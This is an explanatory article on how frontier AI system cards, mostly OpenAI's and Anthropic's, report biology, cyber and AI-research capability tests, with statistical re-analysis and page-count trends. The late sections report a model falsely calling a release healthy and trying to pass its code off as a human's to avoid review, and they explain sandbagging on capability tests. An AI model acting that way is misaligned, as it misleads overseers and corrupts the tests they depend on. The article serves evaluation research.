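# How frontier AI system cards report dangerous capability evaluations, 2023 to 2026

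## System cards and the dangerous capability tests they report

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks found in those tests and the safeguards in place at release. Cards for frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually report dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. People outside the company seldom have any other account of these tests, so what they can conclude about a model depends heavily on how much the developer discloses.

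### From model card to system card

System cards descend from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about fairness. Commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and buyers could not find this out beforehand. The proposed card was one or two pages long and had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, with separate test results for each group of people. They also asked for confidence intervals where possible, and included them in their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

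*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised tightly enough soon to prevent misleading ones. It calls for outside audits as well. These doubts were reasonable. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating such documents automatically, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of model cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

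The content of the cards has since changed more than their name. Cards of the 2019 kind helped buyers judge whether a narrow program suited a particular job. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, released with the model on April 23, 2026, still includes a short test of whether answers differ for users with typically male and female names, but much of the rest deals with weapons, hacking and AI research. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI updated this one the next day, and the account of testing by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, differs between versions. OpenAI at first credited the model with stronger guardrails than its predecessor, but the later text describes its behaviour as consistent with earlier models.

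A system card is easiest to understand alongside the developer's safety framework, a standing policy on which abilities would be too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. The framework covers all of a company's frontier models, and the card gives the evidence for how it applies to one of them. Some developers also publish a separate risk report or framework report, which contains a longer argument about severe risks and may include tests missing from the card. "Model report" is the general name for all these documents.

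New kinds of document continue to appear. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is under control. It presents them as a goal for training runs as well as releases.

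### Domains and types of test

Three threats recur across the frameworks that METR compared: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks the same three, with chemical weapons added to the first, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the laboratory work itself once someone connects it to equipment. In AI research, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model, and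 during development as well for a Critical one.

These thresholds describe what people or machines could do in the world rather than scores on a test, so developers have to use proxies to judge whether a model has reached them.

The easiest proxy to run is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme that a developer can reuse on every new model. Agent tasks are closer to real work. They give the model a computer, a goal and a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that lets it run commands and work in many steps. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated attack scenarios, counting each as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The model passed 14.

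In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and report a judgement, often without a score. SecureBio did some of this with GPT-5.5 in open-ended conversations. The term also covers attempts to break a model's safeguards, which test whether the safeguards hold, regardless of what the model knows.

A human uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task, which is what most thresholds concern. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources such as internet search, set both the same task, and compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes simulations of this kind as the most direct measure of risk widely available, but too expensive to repeat for every model. None of the seven biology and chemistry tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.5 is an uplift study. They mostly measure what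 the model can answer or design alone, although the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with its help.

### One biology test, from question to release

TroubleshootingBench, one of those seven, tests whether a model can identify and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked scientists with relevant doctorates to write out procedures they had used, and to alter several steps of any procedure that came from a publication, so that a model could not have read the answer online. The scientists wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model gives a short written answer. After expert review, the set held 52 procedures and 156 questions.

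Twelve other PhD experts took the test. OpenAI set its indicative threshold, the score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold, at the group's 80th percentile, 36.4%. The card shows GPT-5.5's score only in a chart, which the commentator Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, read as a jump from 36% to 50%. The 50% may be the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses more computation on each answer, since the figure Zvi gives for another test in the set is Pro's. If Zvi read the chart correctly, at least one version of the model did better than most of the experts.

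The other six tests point in several directions.

| Test in the GPT-5.5 card | Size | Comparison point | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions | Median expert, 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions | Expert consensus, 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Not stated | Expert consensus, 80% | Below with refusals excluded; Pro at 81.67% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | In a chart only |
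| Biochemistry knowledge | Not stated | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking | Rise of 1.35 points |
| Protein binding | 43 proteins, 492 sites | 50% correct | 0.4% |
| DNA design | 550 prompts | 80% win rate over a free tool | 13.82% |

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group has no formula for turning scores into a rating, and weighs them with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If the model is rated High, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which takes the final decision, overseen by a committee of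 the board. OpenAI publishes the scope of testing, the results and the reasoning, but may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and chemistry, but the TroubleshootingBench score is very unlikely to have decided this. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating, and had given it to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. By April 2026, a more informative question was whether the model was approaching Critical. OpenAI explicitly argues that it was not in the cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.5 card. The biology section goes no further than High, and OpenAI does not explain there whether the 36.4% line is meant to indicate High or Critical.

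Expert red-teamers also tested the safeguards. They got harmful biological answers from the model itself, but a separate classifier, a program that screens conversations, caught the serious cases. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards) that the testers had found and verified.

Much of this process is discretionary. Leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude, as their title states, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The rules are also changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System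 Card* (2026) has the same High ratings in biology and cybersecurity, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was coming. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, in cybersecurity.

### What a reader needs to know about a score

Elicitation is everything the testers did to get the model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, scaffold, computing budget, and version of the model they used. Readers can use these details to judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the testers. A model that declines to discuss pathogens will fail a pathogen test whatever it knows, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, which lacks the trained refusals,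 or correct for refusals afterwards. For its tacit knowledge test, OpenAI also calculated what the score would be if every refusal counted as a success.

Results also depend on how many tokens (fragments of words) a model can use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

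A baseline is a score, often that of human experts, against which a reader judges the model's score. In the table above, the expert baseline is a median on one test, a consensus on two others and an 80th percentile on a fourth. A model could beat a median baseline while falling well short of the other kinds. The reader also needs to know who the experts were, how long they had and whether they could look things up.

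The Frontier Model Forum explains the reasoning behind expert baselines. If a novice using a model still performs well below expert level on a skill that an attack requires, that skill remains an obstacle. This reasoning works better for ruling out danger than for establishing it, because a model that beats experts at one skill may leave other obstacles in place. It also makes elicitation critical, because a careless test can give a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one.

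Sample size includes the number of test items, the number of attempts at each, and the number of people behind a baseline. It shows how much a result could depend on a few lucky or unusual cases. With twelve experts, for instance, an 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them. The number of attempts also matters because developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and a reader who sees a score without its k will misjudge the model. On the UK institute's hardest short cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5.

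Uncertainty is how far the score might move if the testers repeated the exercise with other items or fresh attempts. Testers usually express it as a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the result. The interval lets readers judge whether a difference between two models, or between a model and a threshold, is real. The institute reported 90.5% for GPT-5.5, plus or minus 12.9 points, and 71.4% for GPT-5.4, plus or minus 19.8 points. These ranges overlap, so GPT-5.5 probably did better, but not clearly.

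### Good tests and good reports

All four details concern what a developer reports, and a developer can report a poor test in great detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say that *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed reporting standard, assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions about risk. Good reporting lets an outsider judge the quality of a test, meaning whether its items capture a skill that an attacker would need and whether the result would carry over to real conditions.

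The GPT-5.5 system card describes its protein binding test in enough detail for a reader to question the result. The model sees five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds to the target, but it isn't told how many bind. OpenAI sets 50% correct as the level of concern, on the stated hypothesis that danger rises sharply once each step of a project succeeds fairly often. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% at pass@4, and OpenAI concludes that it has minimal ability. However, someone who knew there was one binder and guessed at random would be right at least once in four tries about 59% of the time. A score so far below chance may mean that the model named several candidates where the marking required one, in which case the score is weaker evidence about its biology ability than it seems. The card doesn't give the marking rule, which would settle the question.

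The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, working with government partners on scenarios relevant to national security. This could well be a better test than any benchmark, but OpenAI reports only that the work "did not indicate a broad increase" in relevant biological capabilities over an earlier helpful-only model, GPT-5. Without tasks, scores or sample sizes, an outsider cannot tell how large an increase the testing would have detected.

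## How a missing detail changes what a result means

An outsider can sometimes fill in a detail that a developer left out of a system card and see whether the conclusion changes. Arithmetic is enough to check the effect of sample size or repeated attempts. Checking the effect of a change of format or a missing human score requires data from elsewhere, and an outsider can detect weak elicitation only by running the model again.

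### Sample size

A benchmark score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, since testers care more about the underlying skill than about the particular questions they happened to write. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

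$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For a given number of questions, the interval is widest at a score of 50%.

| Questions | Standard error at 50% | 95% half-width | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | about 22 points | A small tool-use benchmark |
| 33 | 8.7 points | about 17 points | Anthropic's bioweapons knowledge questions |
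| 108 | 4.8 points | about 9 points | ProtocolQA, open-ended |
| 350 | 2.7 points | about 5 points | Virology troubleshooting |
| 1,507 | 1.3 points | about 2.5 points | A large question bank, for comparison |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

Anthropic ran the private 33-question test on Claude Opus 4. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, an audit of three model reports, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that readers cannot tell whether the test's questions ask for facts or for planning. The test is also so small that two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 24 percentage points before a reader could tell them apart from the totals alone. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question. This comparison is more precise because models tend to get the same questions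 wrong, so some of the noise cancels out. But it requires question-level results, or at least the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The simple formula works worst when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model fails every question, *p* and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, even if the test had just a few questions. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works at those scores. In their simulations of 100-question tests, the simple formula's 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

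Confidence intervals matter most when a test is very small. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, reports a finding by the outside tester Pattern Labs that o3 solved none of four hard hacking challenges. The 95% Wilson interval for that success rate is 0% to 49%, so the four failures add little to the case that o3 would give attackers only limited help. Pattern Labs had other grounds for that conclusion, including having watched o3 misjudge its own progress.

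Even a published confidence interval can account for less uncertainty than a reader assumes. OpenAI calculated its intervals for o3 by resampling the model's attempts at the same problems. It acknowledges that this method leaves out some of the variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow.

A SecureBio result suggests how large the omitted part can be. In April 2026, SecureBio ran a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 through its 322-question Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. A margin that small can only describe variation between runs. By the formula above, a different set of 322 similar questions could move the score by up to about 5.5 points in either direction. The smaller margin is right for predicting the score on a rerun of the same test, but estimating how good the model is at practical virology requires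 the larger one.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula also assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. A model that misunderstands a procedure may well get all three questions wrong.

Statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of a score:

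$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of questions in each group, and *ρ* measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 36.4%. If the 156 questions were independent, a score at that threshold would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±7.5 points. Assuming a design effect of 2, which corresponds to a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.5 between results within the same procedure, the interval widens to ±10.7 points. If results within each procedure were identical, the test would be equivalent to only 52 independent questions, and the interval would be about ±13 points.

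Measured values of *ρ* vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found about 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from a shared template and about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Applied to the 52 procedures, those values would give half-widths of 11.9 and 7.8 points. Questions about one laboratory procedure probably have more in common than tasks from one software project, but that is a guess.

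Zvi reads the chart as showing GPT-5.5 at roughly 50%. Assuming the same design effect of 2, the interval around that score extends down to about 39%, so the score would still be above the line. A score of 45% would not reliably be above it.

If a card gives only the number of questions, readers may have little idea how precise the score is. Qiu compared two ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems for the same model. The standard deviation of the score across selections was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Reading-comprehension tests have the same weakness because they ask several questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one such test.

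### Attempts

To estimate pass@k, developers usually make *n* attempts at a task, count the *c* successes, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no success. Qiu uses the same estimator and credits it to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts at a task. Its pass@1 is 12.5%. Its pass@12 is the chance that twelve attempts chosen from the sixteen include at least one success. Of the 1,820 ways to choose twelve, 91 (5%) include neither success, so pass@12 is 95%. A system card could therefore use the same sixteen attempts to say that the model usually fails or that it almost always succeeds. Luck also matters more at high *k*. One success in sixteen gives a pass@12 of 75%, compared with zero for no successes, so a single lucky attempt can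 raise the result for a task by 75 percentage points.

For the o3 system card, OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each hacking challenge and reported pass@12, the chance of solving a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. On professional-level challenges, o3 scored 59%. If these challenges were all equally hard for the model, its success rate per attempt would be about 7%. If o3 always solved 59% of them and never solved the others, the rate would be 59%. Without pass@1, a reader cannot tell where in that range the average lies.

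Whether pass@1 or pass@12 matters more depends on the attacker. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked and easily try again, so pass@12 is a fair measure of the danger. Someone with twelve different answers to a laboratory problem may be unable to pick out the right one without running the experiments, so pass@1 better reflects the danger in that case.

The 2025 cards used several measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by an advocacy nonprofit, lists pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for AI research tasks, pass@5 for long virology answers and consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology. Under consensus@32, the model answers 32 times and only its most common answer counts. A model that picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% would score 40% at pass@1 but usually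 get full credit by consensus. Nine countries and the European Union advise testers to document the method because it affects what the score measures, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*.

### Test format

The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, has two formats. The model picks one correct option in the single-answer format and has to identify every correct option in the multiple-response format. With five options, a random guess succeeds one time in five in the single-answer format but only one time in 31 in the multiple-response format.

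OpenAI used the single-answer format for the o3 card, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. That result suggested that OpenAI had made no progress in this area. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, which it recommends, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The nine-point difference is probably real. If SecureBio used the 322 questions in the current version, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, which a question-by-question comparison would probably narrow. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation, the point at which better models stop scoring higher, but 59% would be a low score for that to happen at.

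OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the change in format is not the only possible cause of o3's fall from 59% to 44%. This affects the comparison between o1 and o3 less, since each pair of scores comes from the same version of the test. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the card, so OpenAI had not ignored published advice. For another test in the same card, ProtocolQA, OpenAI explained clearly that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

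The format matters just as much for comparisons over time. GPT-5.5's 52.0% in April 2026 is eight points higher than o3's 44% in the harder format. Comparing it with the 59% in the o3 card from a year earlier, which came from an easier format, would wrongly suggest a decline.

### Human baselines

In its June 2025 model report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind charted the model's results on six chemical and biological tests beside those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on every test. The chart had no human results, so readers could not judge whether any of the scores were high.

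Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with expert scores from three publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. With the expert scores included, the results looked like performance at or near expert level on all six tests, rather than routine improvement between product versions.

Reed and colleagues also disclose that their chart compares experts who took the virology test in the multiple-response format with Gemini, which took the single-answer version. This mismatch favors Gemini. The size of the error is uncertain, but OpenAI gives an average human score of 40% for the single-answer format, and its later card for GPT-5.5 gives a median expert score of 22.1% on virology troubleshooting. If the difference between those figures comes mainly from the format, an expert baseline in Gemini's format would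 be about 18 points higher. Reed and colleagues note no such mismatch for the other five tests.

Even when a developer supplies a baseline, the choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to outperform experts. For the open-ended ProtocolQA test, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. One version of o3, with web browsing and without trained refusals, scored between the two. On a test of tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that rarely appears in print, almost every model OpenAI plotted beat the 80th-percentile expert, at 63%, and none beat the expert consensus, at 80%. OpenAI published both comparison points for each test. If it had published only one, readers would have concluded either that the models had overtaken experts or that experts were still ahead, depending on which one they saw. ProtocolQA's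 108 questions are also too few to settle the comparison, since the confidence interval around a score of 48% would include both baselines.

The human scores also have sampling error, which can be larger than the model's. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only a subset of the questions. On its test of rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. With each question marked right or wrong, that expert could only have scored 0%, 50% or 100%.

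### Elicitation

Refusals are the most obvious way for a test to miss an ability. OpenAI tested o3 with long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. The version without trained refusals scored above 20% at every stage, but the launch candidates consistently refused the questions on operational planning.

Excluding refused questions solves only part of the problem. After excluding refusals, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human pathogens. But Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score is based on less than a tenth of them, quite possibly the more harmless ones.

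The computing budget can affect a result as much as refusals do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, let models use far more tokens on hacking tasks than testers usually allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which many attackers could afford.

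AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with a token budget of 2.5 million and about 4 hours with 50 million. Over the past year's models, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the budget also affects how fast the field appears to move.

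Hacking test results may be unusually sensitive to the compute budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the compute limits on five tests in other fields and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
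| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on software may be small because the tests' usual limits were already high. That does not explain the medicine results, where the limit rose more than six-hundredfold and the scores barely changed. The two large gains are imprecise, with a spread almost as large as the average, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems.

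Part of the gain also depends on help that a real user might not have. In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. They did not test a dedicated biology benchmark. A low score on a hacking test with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, but it is much less clear how much a larger budget would raise a score on biology questions.

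Elicitation can also push a score too high. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts until a model does well on a set of questions may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. On ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, that would leave 22 to 32 for the final score. With so few questions, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval would be 17 to 21 points at a score of 50%.

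### From a corrected score to a judgement of risk

A more accurate reading of a test result can change how fast models appear to be improving without changing the conclusion about risk. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology, but wrote in the card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to reach that point soon. A rise from 35% to 44% on the virology test fits that warning better than two identical scores do, but it does not show that o3 had already crossed the threshold.

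Given the expert scores, Google DeepMind could not have used these six tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe because it fell well below experts, at least once the model and experts were compared on virology in the same format. But the scores do not show that the model would help someone make a weapon.

Re-analysis also doesn't check the questions or the marking. If the answer key is wrong, or the questions have little to do with what an attacker must do, a narrower interval is a more precise estimate of something other than the capability the evaluation was meant to measure.

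Calculation also cannot recover an ability that the testers failed to elicit. A reader who learns that a developer used a small token budget can guess that the score is too low, but the size of the error depends on the task. AISI found that extra tokens multiplied one model's hacking horizon by six but barely improved medical answers. Someone with access to the model would have to rerun a particular biology test with a larger budget to find out how much its score changes.

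## Length, content and missing documents, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can re-analyse a test only if the developer has written it up. The longest system cards are now more than five times as long as the longest in 2023, but some developers have kept theirs to a few pages, put the evidence in other documents, or released a model with no card.

### Page counts

In its 60-page card for GPT-4, from March 2023, OpenAI described the model's risks mostly through sample prompts and answers and the observations of outside experts, with few scores. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has 43 pages, and its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from three months later, has 120. Some of the added pages cover an alignment assessment of whether a model deceives people or acts against their wishes, and a welfare assessment of whether the model might have interests that matter morally.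 Earlier cards had barely touched either subject.

Other developers published much shorter cards or different kinds of documents. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same spring, had six pages. Meta documented Llama 3 in 2024 in a 92-page research paper, most of which explains how Meta built the model.

Anthropic's cards passed 200 pages in 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 pages, and the card for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month, had 232. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking ability. In June, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and is available only to vetted partners. That card had 319 pages, according to *Claude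 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was about a third shorter.

| Date | Developer | Document | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 card | 60 |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3 research paper | 92 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | 43 |
| April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, first version | 6 |
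| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card | 120 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview card | 244 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 card | 232 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | 319 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | About 210 |

Page counts vary slightly between versions. Anthropic added a page of corrections to the Mythos Preview card within a day, bringing it to 245 pages. The Fable 5 card shrank to 317 pages two days after release. In that revision, Anthropic rewrote its description of a new safeguard that stops the model from helping other developers build frontier models, because the safeguard had changed.

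Page counts are no longer available for every developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, is a web page without page numbers. OpenAI revised it on three days that month, rewriting parts of the alignment section, removing a chart that it thought confusing, and correcting some health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. A change log at the top lists these edits, but anyone who cites a result from such a page should still give the date they read it.

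### What fills the pages

The contents lists of three Anthropic cards from 2026 show where the growth came from. The page counts below use the corrected versions and are approximate where two subjects share a page.

| Subject | Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, chemistry and AI research | 27 | 33 | 26 |
| Cyber | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests and agent safety | 17 | 29 | 31 |
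| Alignment | 91 | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Ordinary benchmarks | 15 | 56 | 40 |
| Everything else | 49 | 34 | 23 |
| Total | 245 | 317 | 210 |

Alignment is the largest subject in all three cards, but ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as coding, finance and reading charts, grew more between April and June. They added 41 of the 72 extra pages, and alignment added 28. Agent safety, which covers misuse of models that operate a computer and attacks that hijack them through text they read, also grew, while the welfare chapter became slightly shorter. From June to September the card shrank by 107 pages, 70 of them from the alignment chapter.

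Dangerous capabilities (the first two rows) took up 34 pages of the first card, 45 of the second and 40 of the third, or about 14%, 14% and 19% of their length. Anthropic's June card is much longer than its September card overall, but only five pages longer on the subjects that the company's capability thresholds cover.

Even five pages overstates the growth in reporting on cyber capabilities, because much of the cyber chapter in the later cards covers safeguards, specifically whether the filters catch dangerous requests and whether testers can get past them. The results on what the model can do fill about six pages in the April card, seven in June and six in September. The tests also changed, and only one, an exploit test built on the Firefox browser, has its own heading in all three contents lists.

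Anthropic's biology chapter shifted toward automated tests, a change that its total length doesn't show. For Mythos Preview, the chapter has about four pages on expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, and about four more on automated tests. For Fable 5, it has about one page on human-run evaluations and about ten on automated ones, including long accounts of how well the model designs RNA sequences and makes predictions about the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

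Anthropic already treated the June model as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The open question was whether the model also had CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons and the rare expertise they require. Tests of advanced biological design bear more directly on that question, which was a reason to change the mix. Still, Anthropic called its decision that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and the card contained less human evidence for it, at least measured in pages.

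In the same card, worked examples fill about eight of the 17 pages on automating AI research. Five of them describe mistakes that a competent engineer would probably not make. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. These examples give details that a score would leave out, and they support Anthropic's view that the model remained well below its human engineers. But because Anthropic picked them, they don't show how often the model fails like this. The September card has only about one page on such shortcomings.

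#### Relevant results in other chapters

Counting pages by chapter also misses relevant evidence in other chapters. A model might sandbag any dangerous capability test, meaning that it deliberately does worse than it can, and a low biology score would then mean little. Anthropic discusses sandbagging under alignment, and gave it about three pages in April, six in June and less than one in September. So when the long alignment chapter disappeared, it took with it some material that a careful reader of the biology results would have wanted.

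In another example, from the September card, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now do so well on the test that it may no longer separate them, and because the targets were simulated people. The result bears on a dangerous capability threshold, but it appears in the chapter on agent safety, more than 30 pages after the section on AI research ends, though Anthropic also mentions it in the executive summary.

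OpenAI's summary is more selective. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with seven points that OpenAI presents as the most important things to know about the launch's safety. OpenAI also published a short version separately as its *Safety Overview*. The first of the seven points is the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity. None of them gives a result on biological weapons or on automating AI research, the other two subjects that OpenAI's framework tracks.

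#### Biology sections at other companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed the pages containing each developer's biology evidence. It gave pages 15 to 25 for Claude Opus 4.7 (11 pages), 21 to 28 for GPT-5.5 (8 pages), 15 to 33 for Meta's Muse Spark (19 pages) and 3 to 4 for xAI's Grok 4.1 (2 pages).

Anthropic's biology coverage is not especially long, although its system cards are known for their length. Biology takes up less than 5% of the Opus 4.7 card, and Meta's biology evidence spans a much longer range of pages. These page ranges may also include other material.

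The gap between Grok 4.1 and the rest is harder to dismiss. OpenAI used eight pages for seven tests and other material, and still left out the number of questions in two of the tests. Grok 4.1's two pages cannot describe as many tests in the same detail.

### Evidence spread over several documents

Google's model cards are short partly because it publishes dangerous capability results separately. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, it published a brief model card and put these results in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Someone who compares only documents called "card" will miss the tests and conclude that Google discloses almost nothing. The separate report lets specialists read about severe risk without searching through coding benchmarks, but the split works only if both documents come out together and link to each other.

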